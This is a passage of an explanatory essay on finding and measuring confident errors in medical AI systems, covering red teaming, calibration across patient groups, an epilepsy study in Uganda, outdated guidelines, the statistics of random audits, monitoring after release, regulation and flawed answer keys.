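These versions of ChatGPT are now old, but the approach has spread. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, includes seven studies that used red teaming. It reports that indirect questions in an assertive tone were particularly effective at triggering errors. According to *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026), most medical red teaming still covers isolated subjects or uses few prompts. That study examined each model's worst performance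 as well as its average, which makes sense when the aim is to find gaps.

Rewording questions can also expose errors. In the NOHARM benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that every model did worse when cases were changed in irrelevant ways. They also deliberately trained two models on the benchmark's public cases, and both scored almost perfectly on those but not on the cases kept private. A developer who fixes the errors found in a search therefore needs new questions to check whether the gap has closed.

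### Testing group by group

A confidence signal that works well on average can still fail for some groups of patients. Testoni and Calixto found large differences between specialties, and there can also be large differences between diseases, languages and populations.

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, examined models that predict 25 conditions in intensive care patients. These are not language models. The main one, MedFuse, combines health records with chest X-rays. The table shows its calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual rates, in percentage points.

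| Condition | All patients | Patients with the condition | Patients without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acute and unspecified kidney failure | 2.3 | 24.9 | 10.0 |
| Coronary atherosclerosis | 3.5 | 22.4 | 7.1 |
| Other upper respiratory disease | 0.7 | 92.1 | 5.5 |
| Average of all 25 | 2.1 | 49.2 | 8.9 |

Of the 25 conditions, upper respiratory disease had the best calibration across all patients but the worst among patients who had it. Most patients did not have the disease, so the model could do well on average by predicting a low risk for nearly everyone.

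The middle column makes the calibration look worse than it is, because even a perfectly calibrated model can score badly on this measure. If 10% of patients have a condition and a model gives everyone a 10% risk, the model is perfectly calibrated, but the gap among patients who have the condition is 90 points. The column still shows which patients get confidently wrong predictions. A gap of 92 points implies that patients with an upper respiratory disease received an average predicted risk of about 8%.

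The abstention results are more direct evidence of a problem. MedFuse ranked a patient with a condition above one without it 74% of the time. Withholding the least certain predictions should have raised this figure, but it averaged 71% across thresholds. Some of the decline came from extreme thresholds, where the remaining patients nearly all had the condition or nearly all lacked it. Abstention also worked less well for conditions with a larger calibration error among the patients who had them.

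Small groups are hard to test. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's disease, found that statistical guarantees failed for some high-risk groups, partly because too few patients were available for calibration. The method predicts a range that should contain the true value a set percentage of the time, such as 90%. With n calibration patients in a group, it can guarantee at most n/(n + 1), so five patients allow at most 83%, and a 90% guarantee needs at least nine.

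Developers may also not know which groups to test. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) searched for groups in which clinical risk models performed differently. Most of the groups it found were defined by three or more patient characteristics, so testing one characteristic at a time, such as age or sex, could miss them.

### Epilepsy care in Uganda

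A model may also give patients unlike those in its training data the same confidence scores as textbook cases, as the researcher Maximin Lange describes in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026).

*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with records from 699 patients in Uganda, nearly all of them children. A language model read the clinic notes and suggested three drug combinations, and the researchers checked whether these matched the treating doctor's prescription.

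Two neurologists reviewed 60 visits, chosen to include many mismatches. They traced recurring errors to Western prescribing habits. For example, the model overlooked which drugs were available locally and assumed every new seizure meant the medication had failed, although infections can also cause seizures. Yet the neurologists accepted the model's suggestions in 104 of 120 judgments. A suggestion can be medically acceptable and still be wrong for a particular clinic, so auditors need to know local practice.

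The researchers then had the system learn from the prescriptions of 50 patients. It compared its suggestions with the doctors' choices and added lessons to its instructions when more than one visit supported them. This produced a series of instruction sets, and the referral signal measures how far five of them agree:

confidence in a drug combination = Σ w_k × v_k

Here w_k is the weight of instruction set k, based on its accuracy on other patients, and v_k is 0.85 if that set ranks the combination first, 0.11 if second and 0.04 if third. If the set suggests the same drugs more than once, these values are added together. For example, if all five sets have equal weight, and four rank a combination first while one ranks it second, the confidence is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.11 = 0.70.

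The table shows how often the system's top suggestion matched the doctor's prescription. The system learned only from patients in the first group.

| Cases handled without referral | First group | Second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All cases | 70% | 75% |
| Most confident half | 90% | 95% |
| Most confident quarter | 96% | 99% |
| Confidence of at least 0.85 (56% of cases in both groups) | 86% | 92% |

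The signal clearly separates cases where the system agrees with the doctor from cases where it does not, but many of the confident cases may have been easy. At second and third visits, doctors left the drugs unchanged 85% of the time in the first group and 77% in the second. When they did change the drugs, the system's three suggestions included the new combination only 39% of the time in the first group and 56% in the second.

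Agreement with the doctor also does not show that the treatment was the best one. A doctor may prescribe a drug because it is the only one the clinic has, and the system would learn to do the same.

### Guidelines revised after training

A developer can find outdated knowledge by writing cases for which the old and new guidelines lead to different answers. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* did this with five cases of chronic hepatitis B, days after the World Health Organization revised its 2015 guideline in 2024. GPT-4's recommendations were 51% consistent with the new guideline when it relied on its own knowledge and 91% consistent when it had the new text.

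Newer models still have trouble applying a guideline revision even when they can read it. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 revised guideline recommendations. For each one, they gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, then had GPT-5 judge the models' updated recommendations.

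| Model | Recognized the revision | Clinically correct | Applied the revision fully |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and found that 144 applied the revision incompletely. Of those 144, 61 were clinically wrong and some had only minor omissions.

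Qwen3-4B kept outdated advice in 10.6% of cases where a guideline revision extended a recommendation to more people, compared with 3.0% where it added a new one. The mammogram revision extended routine screening to women in their forties, so it is the riskier kind. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced the overall rate of outdated advice from 5.9% to 4.3%, but did not significantly increase the share of revisions the model applied fully.

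Models also cannot reliably predict what a new guideline will recommend. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, models asked to predict a cancer guideline update before its publication were right only 37% to 40% of the time, although the trial results behind it were already public. Someone therefore has to track new guidelines and add test cases for them.

### Auditing a random sample

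A random audit can find errors that no one thought to look for, which deliberate searches miss. The developer draws answers at random from those above the confidence threshold, and clinicians check them against current sources.

Suppose clinicians check 300 independent answers and find no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the audit supports an error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. When there are no errors, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers checked. If the clinicians find one error in the 300 answers, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

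The same audit gives almost no information about rare topics. If a topic makes up one in 10,000 questions, the chance that it appears at least once among n audited answers is 1 − 0.9999^n. For 1,000 answers, the chance is about 10%.

| Answers checked, no errors found | Error rate is probably below | Chance of including the rare topic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 5.8% | 0.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3% |
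| 1,000 | 0.3% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

A system could therefore get every question on this topic wrong and still pass an audit of 1,000 answers nine times out of ten. Wu and colleagues likewise argue that reviewing samples cannot systematically detect rare, severe failures. If the developer already suspects the topic, writing 50 questions about it takes much less work than auditing 30,000 answers. A sensible plan includes both methods, with the random audit estimating the overall error rate and the targeted questions covering topics where an error would be dangerous.

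These limits also assume that the clinicians recognize every error. If they notice only half of the errors, finding none in 300 answers suggests that the error rate is below about 2%.

### After release

Once people are using the system, complaints and incident reports will expose some errors. Attenberg and colleagues point out that credit card fraud eventually comes to light because customers report it, but a missed page of hate speech usually does not. Errors in health advice fall somewhere in between. A dangerous drug combination may send someone to a hospital, but a woman who follows outdated screening advice may never learn it was outdated.

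Even severe harm may not lead to a useful report. In the bromism case, the doctors never saw the conversation. The system should therefore store each question and answer with the model version, any retrieved documents and the confidence signal. The developer can then check whether a stricter confidence threshold would have stopped the answer. If the confidence was high, the developer can search similar questions for the same error.

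The error rate can also change when the mix of users changes, even if the model stays the same. Suppose confident answers are wrong 5% of the time for most users and 20% of the time for pregnant users. If pregnant users ask 10% of the questions, the overall error rate is 6.5%. If they ask 40%, the overall rate is 11%.

In the Ugandan results, the same threshold of 0.85 let through mismatches in 14% of cases in one group of patients and 8% in the other. A simple statistical model that learned from the first group did far worse on the second. For patients on one drug at their first visit, its top three suggestions included the doctor's choice 71% of the time in the first group and only 38% in the second. Rajesh and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on separate data before use and monitoring it as the mix of patients changes.

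Recalibration needs enough newly checked cases. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested kidney disease models on 97 patients from a different source. For some models, the uncertainty interval around the calibration error was up to 18 percentage points wide, which made the estimate too imprecise to set a threshold.

### What regulators require

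Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, a study of calibrated confidence in medical imaging, cite two documents that illustrate the current regulatory position. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, guard against relying on them too much, and disregard their output. It does not require a calibrated confidence score for each answer. For AI in medical devices, these obligations apply from August 2027 at the earliest.

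The other document is a 2026 discussion paper in which the US Food and Drug Administration seeks feedback on regulating medical devices that use generative AI. It sets no requirements. US rules already require device manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. But whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use, so a general chatbot whose terms exclude diagnosis and treatment may fall outside these rules.

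### When the answer key is wrong

An auditor can mark an answer wrong only if someone knows the right one, and even answer keys contain errors. Physicians who reviewed common medical test sets for *Medmarks* (2026) found questions that nobody could answer as written, including some that referred to a missing photograph or heart tracing. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), which uses hospital records, physicians reviewed 241 items and noted 63 times that a model's answer was clinically correct but counted as wrong under the answer key. In every reference answer about medication changes, drugs ordered in the hospital had been confused with drugs prescribed at discharge.

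An outdated answer key can make an improved model look worse. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on current cancer guidelines. Its accuracy on lung cancer cases with a current key rose from 45% to 58%, but its score fell from 33% to 23% on MedGUIDE, an older test whose lung cancer answers the researchers describe as largely outdated. GPT-5.4 scored 82% on the same MedGUIDE questions, so either it still gives much of the old advice or the key is less outdated than the researchers think.

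Some questions don't have a known correct answer yet. If an 80-year-old woman asks whether she should have a screening mammogram, an auditor can check only whether the answer explains that the evidence is insufficient. Accepted advice can also turn out to be wrong, and until it changes, an auditor will pass a model that confidently repeats it.
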